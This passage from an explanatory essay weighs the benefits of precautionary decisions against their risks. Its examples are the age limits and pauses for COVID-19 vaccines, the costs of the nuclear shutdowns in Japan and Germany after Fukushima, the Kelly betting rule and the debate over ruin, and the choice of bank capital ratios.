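| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

If a clot is as bad as an admission to intensive care, the threshold for stopping the vaccine is the number of admissions it prevents. For people in their twenties, the same clot risk of 1.1 was above the threshold in March but well below it at the winter peak, when infections were ten times as common. The risk equals the threshold at about 3 infections per 10,000 people a day.

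The clot risk comes once but protection continues, so even at the March level, the benefit to people in their twenties would exceed the harm after about five months. But if they could get a different vaccine in four weeks, waiting would lose them only four weeks of protection. At the March level, that protection would prevent about 0.2 admissions per 100,000 people, so waiting would be better. At the winter peak it would prevent nearly 2, enough to make vaccinating immediately the better choice.

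The comparison leaves out milder hospital cases, lasting symptoms and the protection of other people, all of which would raise the thresholds. Including them could reverse the result for people in their twenties, for whom the two numbers were close.

On the day the figures appeared, British advisers recommended that people under 30 have a different vaccine if possible. The EMA set no age limit, and The Week's *The AstraZeneca blood clot risk in context* links the difference to higher infection rates on the continent. A month later, with infections in Britain still falling, the advisers raised the age to 40. Australia, which had very little COVID-19, chose 60. Medical Xpress (2021) explained that this limit assumed a mild outbreak and that a severe one would change the balance of benefits and risks.

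Not every limit followed this logic. France restricted the vaccine to people over 55 although the virus was spreading faster there than in Britain. On the Winton Centre's figures, that makes sense only if younger people could get another vaccine quickly. South Africans could not get another quickly when their government paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April, because it had already dropped AstraZeneca's in February and had little else to offer. According to a review published by PLOS, the pause hit the country hard.

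### Whether a pause protects trust

Supporters of the pauses also argued that people accept vaccines partly because they believe somebody is watching for side effects. If regulators don't pause and the danger later proves real, people may refuse other vaccines too. On this view, the benefits of those other vaccines are a reason to pause sooner. Critics feared that a pause would itself convince people that vaccines were dangerous.

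Jain and Lorgelly tested this on actual vaccinations. They compared the change in uptake in the 19 countries that paused AstraZeneca with the change in the 9 that did not (a difference-in-differences analysis). Uptake of first doses of any COVID-19 vaccine rose everywhere, but by about 0.5 percentage points less in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be chance. But judging by their statistics, the true effect of a pause could have been anything from roughly 6 points less uptake to 5 points more. People in the countries that did not pause had also read the news, so the comparison would miss part of any effect.

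Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, used the same method on a survey of 35,390 unvaccinated people but found that the share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 5 to 7 points more in countries that suspended the vaccine. Respondents were recruited through Facebook and reported their intentions, which may not match what they later did. The increase may also have been brief. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, probably using the same survey, found a 4-point rise that mostly disappeared after a week. People who trusted science hardly reacted, while hesitancy among the rest rose by over 8 points more.

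The most dramatic result comes from a survey in Luxembourg and its surroundings. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) compared people who responded just before the EMA's statement of March 18 with people who responded just after it. Willingness to be vaccinated was almost 50 points higher in the later group. But the basic estimate used only 132 responses and has a plausible range of 14 to 93 points, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

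American surveys mostly found little change after the Johnson & Johnson pause. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, tracked daily surveys of 56,193 unvaccinated adults. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then leveled off. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the most willing people kept getting vaccinated and leaving the group. The COVID States Project, in *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use*, avoided this problem by interviewing the same people before and after the pause, and found slightly less hesitancy afterward. Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, found no overall change in Census Bureau data, but people already hesitant became more worried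 about safety.

Kohler (2022) disagrees in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford honors thesis that models how vaccination would have continued without the pause. Kohler estimated that the pause left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June, leading to as many as 500 extra deaths. This estimate depends on how fast vaccination would have slowed anyway as the country ran out of people eager to get vaccinated, which is hard to know. The surveys make an effect that large unlikely. Still, if even 1 percent of the estimated effect was real, the pause led to about five deaths and prevented one to three cases of clotting.

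The evidence therefore suggests that a short pause does not destroy public confidence, but it gives little support to the claim that a pause builds it. Salmon and colleagues argue that investigating openly helps keep public attitudes resilient, but found that the pause had mixed effects on how people viewed the safety system. None of these studies could test the case that most worries supporters of pauses, in which regulators keep quiet and the public finds out later.

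A regulator can also be open about a vaccine's risk without pausing its use. Britain kept using the AstraZeneca vaccine throughout March 2021, published its clot figures, and changed its advice for the age group that benefited least.

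## Nuclear power after Fukushima: what shutting down cost

Most of the vaccine pauses of 2021 ended within days or weeks. But after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, two of the world's largest economies turned off much of their nuclear power for years. Economists have since tried to estimate what people lost as a result.

### The shutdowns

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power supply for the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan had 54 reactors at the time, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Utilities had to stop each one regularly for inspection, and after the accident they could not get permission to restart them. By May 2012 every reactor was off. Two at the Ohi plant restarted that summer and ran for a little over a year, but Japan then had no nuclear power until August 2015.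 Utilities burned imported gas, oil and coal instead.

Germany had planned to give up nuclear power by about 2022, but Angela Merkel's government had pushed the last closure into the 2030s. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 people protested across the country. The government took eight older reactors offline almost immediately, and by the end of May it had decided to close all 17 by 2022, even though Germany's reactor safety commission had just reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima's. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

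Neither rising operating costs nor falling demand for electricity led either country to close its reactors, so it is easier to trace later changes in prices and pollution to the closures.

### Costlier heating in Japan

Imported fuel made electricity in Japan more expensive, and prices rose most, by as much as 38 percent, in regions whose utilities had relied most on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions to estimate how much people cut their electricity use when prices rose, and how many more of them died in very cold weather. Many Japanese homes have electric heating, and cold is dangerous for old people and those with heart disease.

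"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" estimates that higher electricity prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the national total was about 4,600.

The main weakness is that the estimate may attribute to prices some deaths caused by the government's campaign to save electricity, which asked for larger savings in regions that had lost more nuclear power. That matters for energy policy but less for counting deaths from the shutdown, since the shutdown led to both the price changes and the campaign. For that count, scaling up from 21 cities is a bigger problem, because homes, winters and prices differ across Japan. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

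For comparison, nobody died of acute radiation sickness in the accident. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation, and John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson projected in 2012 that radiation would eventually cause about 130 deaths. The evacuation was much deadlier, partly because frail patients had to leave hospitals and nursing homes in a hurry. Neidell and colleagues used a figure of 1,232 evacuation deaths. Fukushima Prefecture has since recognized more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths, although some were due more to the earthquake and tsunami.

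The shutdown killed more than three times as many people as the lower count for the accident and evacuation together, and about twice as many as the higher count. Both comparisons depend on the national estimate of deaths from the shutdown, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities alone are slightly fewer than even the lower count.

Comparing the deaths from the shutdown with those in 2011 is also the wrong way to decide whether to shut down, because closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident. The shutdown caused about 1,200 extra deaths a year. If another accident would kill 2,400 people, the shutdown saved lives overall only if the reactors would otherwise have had such an accident at least every two years or so. This count of deaths leaves out the homes and livelihoods that people also lose in an accident.

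### More coal in Germany

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) examines pollution and financial costs, as well as prices, for the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017.

Simply comparing the years before and after 2011 would not isolate the effect of the closures, because much else changed in those years. Germany more than doubled its renewable generating capacity, and coal became cheaper. So the economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants. They used it to predict how much electricity each plant would produce each hour with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions was their estimate of the phase-out's effect.

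On average, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and lignite, a dirtier coal, replaced most of the rest. Wholesale prices rose by only about 4 percent, but carbon dioxide emissions from German power plants rose by 13 percent.

To estimate deaths, Jarvis and colleagues took the extra sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot from each plant and applied earlier estimates of the harm such emissions do. This gave about 1,100 deaths a year. They valued these at $7.9 million each, a German figure for the value of a statistical life. The whole account, in billions of dollars a year, looks like this:

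| Effect of the phase-out | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Damage to the climate | 1.8 |
| Costlier generation and imports | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less nuclear waste and accident risk | −0.2 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 12.2 |

The figure of 1,100 deaths is an estimate, and the total depends heavily on it. As a check, the economists used readings from pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometers. This put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths. Although the first estimate is about twice the second, they regard the two as consistent, and they prefer the higher one because it covers more pollutants over a larger area.

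Another weakness is that nobody can know how Germany's power system would have developed if the reactors had stayed open. The phase-out led the government to raise its target for renewable power. When the economists assumed that this produced an extra 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2017, which they consider an upper bound, their cost estimate fell to $10.4 billion. Their model also had hourly output for individual plants only from 2015, after most of the closures.

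The later published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2022) gives a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. It uses data up to 2019, when coal and imports were still the main replacements, according to *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022). The estimate has fallen a good deal, but the conclusion that closing the reactors did more harm than good has not changed.

### The accident that did not happen

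The studies can estimate the cost of closing reactors because the closures happened. The benefit of closing them was to prevent an accident that might never have happened anyway, and comparing regions or years can't measure the probability of that accident. Jarvis and colleagues based their $0.2 billion estimate of this benefit, which also covers waste, on earlier estimates of roughly $1 to $4 per megawatt-hour of nuclear power. Even at $30 per megawatt-hour, about ten times the usual figure, the benefit would be only $2 billion a year.

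They also asked how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to break even. They assumed that the reactors would have closed ten years later without the phase-out, which meant that the phase-out reduced nuclear output over 21 years. At $12 billion a year, that costs about $250 billion. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion, so the closures would break even if they prevented a one-in-three chance of an accident that size.

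The yearly figure is easier to compare with other risks. If closing the reactors costs C a year and an accident would cost D, closure breaks even when the yearly probability of an accident is C/D. With C at $12.2 billion and D at $750 billion, that is 1.6 percent, or about 1 in 60. The published range gives lower thresholds, taking a euro as worth $1.13:

| Yearly cost of closure | Accident costs $330 billion | Accident costs $750 billion | Accident costs $7.5 trillion |
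|---|---|---|---|
| $12.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| €8 billion | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| €3 billion | 1.0% | 0.45% | 0.045% |

The first two accident columns are the low and high estimates for Fukushima, and the last is ten times the high one.

The world's record suggests that the real risk was far below these figures. Germany had just under 4 percent of the world's reactors, so if they were about as safe as the rest, a 1.6 percent yearly risk in Germany would mean an accident like Fukushima somewhere in the world every two and a half years. Such accidents have been much rarer than that. Germany's own record cannot settle the question, because a country with a 1.6 percent yearly chance of a severe accident would still have a 38 percent chance of going 60 years without one.

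Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette that the world has a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany's share of that risk is between 1 in 5,400 and 1 in 2,200 a year. At the higher risk, an accident would have to cost about $26 trillion, or 35 times the high estimate for Fukushima, to justify a phase-out that costs $12.2 billion a year. If the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year, an accident ten times as expensive as Fukushima would be enough.

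The case for closure is weak but not absurd. It requires assuming the lowest estimate of the cost of closure, the highest estimate of the risk, and an accident far worse than any so far, perhaps one that forces the residents of a large city to relocate.

Ordinary risk aversion strengthens the case for closure only slightly. A loss of $750 billion is about a fifth of what Germany produced in 2017. If the whole loss fell in one year and the government spread it evenly across the population, someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (gamma) of 2 would count it as about 25 percent worse than its dollar value. To justify closure on the original figures, accident losses would have to count for at least 35 times their dollar value. A society might still choose to put extra weight on avoiding sudden disasters, but it should know that closing plants for that reason means several hundred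 deaths a year or more.

Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents because such accidents are highly visible, while nobody can identify which deaths a coal plant caused.

### Whether people accept more risk for more benefit

Nuclear engineers were already trying to understand such attitudes in the 1960s. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, who had led a company that built reactors, proposed inferring them from the risks people already lived with instead of asking how much risk they would accept. He reasoned that if society has used a technology for decades and people still die from it at a steady rate, society accepts that rate.

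Starr drew three tentative conclusions. People accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. They judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The risk they accept also rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would tolerate about eight times the risk from a technology that was twice as useful.

This is a much steeper relationship than the one-off rule gives for small risks. Under that rule, if stopping is worth 100, raising the value of success from 101 to 102 doubles the benefit and roughly doubles the stopping threshold, from 1 to about 2 percent.

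Starr derived the cube rule partly from miners' pay, since accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage. He then plotted the risks and benefits of several activities, such as driving and flying, and thought he saw the same pattern. Otway and Cohen, two researchers at a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reanalyzed his data in *Revealed Preferences* (1975) and found that the pattern mostly disappeared.

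Otway and Cohen's best point is that miners receive most of their pay for their work and only a small part for the danger. When they subtracted a basic wage of about $2.00 an hour, the remaining pay rose roughly in line with the risk. For example, if one mine pays $2.70 an hour and another that is twice as dangerous pays $3.40, the total wage is 26 percent higher at the second mine. Since 1.26 cubed is about 2, risk appears to rise with the cube of the wage. But the extra pay for danger has doubled with the risk, from $0.70 to $1.40.

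The other activities did not follow a cube rule either. For voluntary risks, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For involuntary risks it was about 6, but that fit used just three points, because Starr had placed a fourth, natural hazards, arbitrarily. The two lines cross, which also undermines the claim that people accept voluntary risks 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones. Starr's measure of benefit was also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it, while an estimate based on utilities' sales would be at most about $100. Under a cube rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

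Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 1978. People may live with a risk without accepting it, because they don't know about it or can't reduce it. So the psychologists asked people directly, as researchers later did with multiple sclerosis patients. Their 76 participants, from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, rated 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most current risks were too high, and their ratings of current risk bore little relation to their ratings of benefit. But the levels of risk they said would be acceptable tended to be higher for activities with larger benefits. This partly supports Starr's claim as a description of what people want, but not as a description of the risks they currently live with.

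The survey also showed that people consider more than the number of deaths. They worry most about risks they dread, such as ones that could kill many people at once, and about risks that are new and poorly understood.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013, two years after Fukushima (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Participants gave nuclear power a risk score of 64, higher than any other item except handguns and well above cars, at 50. They also gave it a benefit score of 58, above the average of 42. They wanted it to be about two and a half times safer, which would lower its risk score to about 25, close to the average acceptable level for all 30 items. These figures suggest that people wanted nuclear power to be much safer because they believed it was unusually dangerous, not because they held it to an unusually strict limit.

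Across the 30 items, average acceptable risk did not rise with average benefit (the correlation is about −0.2). Smoking had the lowest benefit score but an acceptable risk of more than twice the average. This may be because participants gave the acceptable risk as a multiple of the present risk, which probably kept their answers close to what they were used to.

### A limit that ignores the benefit

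American regulators set safety goals for nuclear plants by comparing the danger from a reactor with other dangers in people's lives, without measuring the benefits of nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement on these goals in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted a final version in 1986. For the average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. According to the NRC, the statement was not a regulation, but it influenced the agency's decisions about whether to require improvements at existing plants.

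At the time, an American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal came to 5 in 10 million. The second came to about 2 in a million. Both goals would stay the same whether a reactor replaced a coal plant or a wind farm.

If all 1,100 deaths from the extra air pollution were in Germany, the average German faced an added risk of about 13 in a million a year, more than six times the NRC's cancer goal for people who live near a reactor. A regulator who closed a plant for narrowly missing that goal could easily expose people to a greater danger from its replacement.

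The 1986 goals also miss much of the harm that a nuclear accident does, because they cover only deaths from accidents and cancer. Fukushima caused no prompt radiation deaths and probably few cancers, but it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. The goals can therefore be too strict about deaths and too lax about displacement.

Congress and the White House have since told the NRC to pay attention to benefits. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society, and the NRC adopted new wording in January 2025. In May 2025 President Donald Trump went further with an executive order in which he criticized the agency for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without considering the drawbacks of doing so. He told the NRC to weigh the benefits of nuclear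 power for the economy and national security alongside safety, health and the environment. He also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, asked the agency to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation are harmful, and gave it until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

Reviews have become faster. In December 2025, about nine months ahead of the original schedule, the NRC's staff finished the safety review for a new type of reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. In August 2025 the agency cleared the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan, which shut in 2022, to load fuel again. But Trump fired one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and critics fear that the agency will approve what the White House wants.

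Under the one-off rule, the benefits belong in the decision, but they are hard to measure. Germany lost about 21 lives for each terawatt-hour of nuclear power it gave up, or roughly 200 a year for a large reactor. A reactor that replaces wind or solar power saves almost no lives in this way. As with the dam in Hells Canyon, only the advantage over the best alternative counts, and for nuclear power that advantage shrinks as other sources get cleaner. National security benefits are much harder to quantify, so a regulator who wants to approve a plant can always say they are large enough.

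There is also a reason to keep promoting a technology somewhat separate from judging its safety. Congress created the NRC in 1974 because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had been doing both. It may be better for elected politicians to decide how much risk the benefits justify, and for the regulator to judge whether each plant stays within that limit.

### Restarts and reversals

Several governments have changed their minds since the shutdowns. Deschenes notes that South Korea had paused its phase-out by 2022 because of concerns about energy security. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the law that required the country's reactors to close. Taiwan shut its last reactor the same month, and in August most voters in a referendum favored restarting it, but too few took part for the result to count.

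In February 2025 Japan dropped its official aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. Fourteen reactors had restarted by then. In January 2026 TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a unit at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest nuclear plant.

Japan could restart reactors because its utilities had gone to the expense of keeping many idle ones in working order and improving their defenses against earthquakes and tsunamis, though they scrapped about 20 others. Germany did not keep that option. By the time Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, the plants' owners had spent years dismantling them.

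## Betting and bank capital: growth against ruin

A country that closes its reactors can pay to build new ones later, but a gambler who loses all her money is ruined, because she can't place another bet. Ruin is easiest to study in betting, where the gambler knows the odds and faces the same choice repeatedly.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet on a coin that comes up heads 60 percent of the time. If she bets on heads, she either gains as much as she staked or loses the stake. Each dollar she bets earns 20 cents on average, so staking everything every time gives her the largest average fortune. After 20 bets the average is about $3,800. But she has money left only if she wins all 20, and the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000. She would then have about $105 million, and this one outcome makes up the whole average.

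In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Gains and losses multiply when someone keeps reinvesting, so a 50 percent gain followed by a 50 percent loss leaves only 75 percent of the original sum. Kelly therefore maximized the average logarithm of wealth, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Let p be the chance of winning, b the amount won per dollar staked, and f the share of wealth staked. The average growth per bet is

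p × log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f).

Raising f increases the first term and reduces the second. Growth is fastest where the two effects balance:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = p − (1 − p)/b.

For the coin, f is 0.6 − 0.4/1, or 20 percent. If the gambler wins the expected 12 of her 20 bets, she ends with about $150. If a win pays ten to one, the best stake rises to 56 percent. It never exceeds 60 percent, however large the prize, because she still loses four times in ten and needs money for the next bet.

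Staking too much does more harm than staking too little. At half the Kelly stake, a gambler gets about three-quarters of the growth, with much smaller swings. At double the stake, her wealth slowly shrinks even though every bet is in her favor. This matters when she doesn't know the exact odds. If she stakes 20 percent of her wealth at even money because she thinks a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the true figure is 55 percent, her wealth won't grow.

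### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the Kelly rule for decades and restated his case in 1979. He accepted that a Kelly bettor who plays for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different share of their wealth. But the Kelly bettor isn't necessarily better off on average, because a bolder bettor sometimes wins far more. Whether those rare wins make up for the bolder bettor's usual losses depends on how much she values extra wealth.

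Kelly's stake maximizes expected utility only for someone with logarithmic utility, which means a risk aversion coefficient (gamma) of 1. Other people should stake more or less than that, however many bets they expect to make. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the best stakes are:

| Gamma | Even money | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 95% | 99.96% |
| 1 (Kelly) | 20% | 56% | 60% |
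| 2 | 10% | 21% | 4% |

With a gamma of 0.5, a large enough prize justifies risking nearly everything. With a gamma of 2, the gambler stakes more at first as the prize grows, and then less. Her utility has a ceiling, so when the prize is enormous, a small stake can bring her close to that ceiling while the rest of her money stays safe. She can do this only because she chooses the size of the bet. A society has a similar choice only if it can adopt a technology partially, such as in one province or at low power.

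Samuelson was right that the Kelly rule doesn't suit everyone, but nobody with a gamma of 1 or more should stake more than the Kelly share.

Ruin also matters to people who care only about averages if it destroys income they could not have staked. Suppose a firm expects to earn 10 a year for 20 years. It can take a gamble that earns an extra 20 with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise bankrupts it. Counting only this year's earnings, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10, or 17. But bankruptcy would cost the firm all 200, so the true value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200, or −2. In the one-off rule, those later earnings belong in U0.

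### Whether to leave ruin out of the calculation

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks nobody should weigh ruin against benefits. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues defend a strong form of the precautionary principle, but only for cases where harm could spread irreversibly through a whole system. In those cases, they would require near-certainty that an action is safe, however large its benefits.

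Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable," partly because small risks add up when repeated. A 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look reasonable as a one-off, but someone who accepts it today has the same reason to accept another tomorrow. After 10,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and after 70,000 it is 99.9 percent. They also argue that permanent destruction does infinite harm, so its expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, and no finite gain can outweigh it.

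Taleb and colleagues exempt small-scale nuclear power from their rule because engineers have studied its dangers and an accident would stay local. They also exempt vaccines, but they apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread. They answer the objection that nothing is totally safe by saying that a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not wipe out humanity. Supporters of modified crops say the crops could prevent famine. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette, and they blame hunger on bad policy, such as burning corn as fuel.

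The repetition argument is correct for a risk that stays the same size. But if each new risk is half as large as the one before, starting at 1 in 10,000, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000. This supports limiting the total risk society takes over time, which could still leave room for some risks.

A worse problem with the argument from infinity is that every option carries some risk of ruin. Doing nothing leaves people exposed to asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. If ruin is infinitely bad, so is every option, and the calculation can't rank them. One response is to choose whichever option makes ruin least likely, but this can favor the risky technology. Suppose civilization faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin each year, and a new technology would halve that chance but add a one-time risk of 1 in 1,000. Over any period longer than about 20 years, the technology would reduce the total risk,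 even if it brought no other benefit.

Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are zero for practical purposes, since life on Earth has survived natural shocks for 3 billion years. That is good evidence that natural dangers are small in any one century, but it isn't evidence about the danger from nuclear weapons. And if they count a small enough probability as zero, they too are using a threshold. When they reply that people could end hunger in other ways, they also concede that benefits count, because they are disputing how large the forgone benefits are.

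The Kelly rule might seem to support them, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If a gambler with logarithmic utility can't choose the size of a bet, she should take it only when the chance of losing is below these thresholds:

| Share of wealth lost | Even money | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 72% | 90% |
| 99% | 13% | 34% | 60% |
| 99.99% | 7% | 21% | 43% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

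Larger prizes raise the threshold in every row except the last. At odds of 10 to 1, she would accept a one-in-five chance of keeping only a ten-thousandth of her wealth, but no chance of losing everything. Few people who worry about ruin see such a sharp difference between the two. As with Weitzman's theorem, the infinity disappears if extinction counts as an extremely large but finite loss, and the threshold is then very low but still rises with the benefits.

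### What bank capital is for

A financial crisis can ruin a bank, but the country survives and at least partly recovers. Bank regulators therefore weigh growth against the risk of collapse using explicit numbers.

Suppose a bank lends $100, of which it borrowed $95 from depositors and others and got $5 from its shareholders. The $5 is its *capital*. If borrowers fail to repay $4, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe, but if borrowers fail to repay $6, the bank can't pay everyone it owes. Regulators set the minimum capital as a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which safer loans count for less than their full value. A $200,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 20 percent counts as $40,000, so under a 13 percent requirement the bank needs $5,200 of capital for it.

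More capital makes banks safer but also makes loans more expensive, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. In 2015 the Bank of England assumed a gap of about 10 percentage points. At that gap, replacing $1 of borrowing with $1 of capital would cost a bank about 10 cents a year, which it could pass on to its customers. The real increase is smaller because investors accept lower returns from a safer bank, which economists call the Modigliani-Miller offset. Still, more expensive loans reduce investment and make the economy slightly smaller.

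An extra percentage point of capital is worthwhile as long as

fall in the yearly chance of a crisis × cost of a crisis > output lost each year.

### How the answer depends on permanent damage

The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the major economies, compared the benefits and costs of higher bank capital in 2010 while writing new standards after the financial crisis. It used several central banks' models and a survey of past crises, which had occurred in a typical country every 20 to 25 years. It estimated that raising capital from 7 to 8 percent of risk-weighted assets would cut the yearly chance of a crisis from 4.6 to 3.0 percent, and that each extra percentage point of capital would lower output by about 0.09 percent.

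Estimates of the cost of a crisis varied much more. The typical loss was 19 percent of a year's GDP if the economy eventually returned to its old path, and 158 percent if the crisis did large permanent damage. The median of all the studies was 63 percent. At that figure, raising capital from 7 to 8 percent is worth 1.6 percent × 0.63, or about 1 percent of GDP a year, which is 11 times its cost. At 19 percent, it is still worth three times its cost.

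Each further point helps less, because less risk remains to be removed. Assume for simplicity that every point removes a third of the remaining risk and costs 0.09 percent of output. The best capital ratio is then:

| Damage from a crisis | Cost, as a share of a year's GDP | Best capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 19% | 10% |
| Median estimate | 63% | 13% |
| Large and permanent | 158% | 16% |

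Permanent damage matters so much because even a small yearly loss adds up. A crisis that lowers output by 10 percent for five years costs about half a year's GDP. If output stays 10 percent lower forever, the cost is two years' GDP at a discount rate of 5 percent.

David Miles, Jing Yang and Gilberto Marcheggiano, then at the Bank of England, reached a higher figure soon afterward. They used the share prices of British banks to estimate how far investors' returns fall as a bank becomes safer, and found that this cancels almost half of the extra cost of capital. They estimated the chance of a crisis from a long record of slumps in many countries, including rare and very deep ones, so their distribution of losses had a fat tail. They assumed that a crisis lowers output by 10 percent, with three-quarters of the fall lasting five years and the rest permanent. At a discount rate of 2.5 percent,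 that costs roughly 140 percent of a year's GDP, most of it from the permanent part. They put the best capital ratio at about 16 to 20 percent, well above what regulators required.

A later study by Bank of England staff gave a lower range, 10 to 14 percent. It used the same basic method but put the cost of a crisis at just under half a year's GDP, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Much of the difference comes from *resolution*, authorities' powers to close or rescue a failing bank in an orderly way without a public bailout. The Bank judged in 2015 that effective resolution lowered the appropriate ratio by about 5 percentage points. A country that can limit the damage from a crisis can therefore accept a higher chance of one.

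The Bank of England has also reviewed 14 studies of the best capital ratio published since 2015. Firestone and colleagues put it at 13 to 26 percent for the United States, and a Swedish estimate that assumed very costly crises ran from 25 to 60 percent. Several models in which crises do limited damage gave 9 to 12 percent. Estimates tend to be higher when crises are assumed to do more damage, but the studies also differ in how expensive they assume capital to be. Recent research suggests that losses from crises are long-lasting, in some cases persisting for decades, which favors the higher figures.

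### Countries that grew faster with crises

In 2008, Romain Rancière, Aaron Tornell and Frank Westermann challenged a premise of these studies. They found that countries with occasional financial crises grew faster on average between 1960 and 2000 than countries with stable credit. Thailand, for example, grew faster than India over the last two decades of the century, despite a severe crisis in 1997.

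The study measured exposure to crises by the skewness of credit growth, which is strongly negative when long booms end in sudden collapses. Volatility would not have distinguished these collapses from harmless ups and downs. The study's explanation is that firms struggle to borrow and invest less where courts enforce contracts poorly, but lenders lend more freely if they expect the government to rescue them in a crisis. The economy then invests more and grows faster, but sometimes crashes.

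The trade-off works much like repeated betting. Suppose a cautious country grows by 3 percent a year, while a bolder one grows by 3.5 percent but has a crisis every 20 years. The bolder country stays ahead as long as each crisis permanently destroys less than about 9 percent of its output. If crises destroy more, it falls behind in the long run, although it looks more successful for most of each 20-year period.

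This evidence is a weaker argument against bank capital in rich countries. The link was strongest in financially open economies with middling contract enforcement, and the data end before the 2008 crisis. Fast-growing countries may also attract the lending that later collapses, in which case growth causes the risk rather than the reverse.

The capital studies generally assume that expensive loans make the economy slightly smaller without slowing its growth. But if an extra percentage point of capital slowed annual growth by just 0.01 percentage points, the losses would build up. At a discount rate of 5 percent, they would be equivalent to losing 0.2 percent of output every year, more than twice the Basel Committee's estimate. At the median crisis cost, the best capital ratio in the simplified calculation would fall from 13 to 11 percent.

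### Britain's lower benchmark

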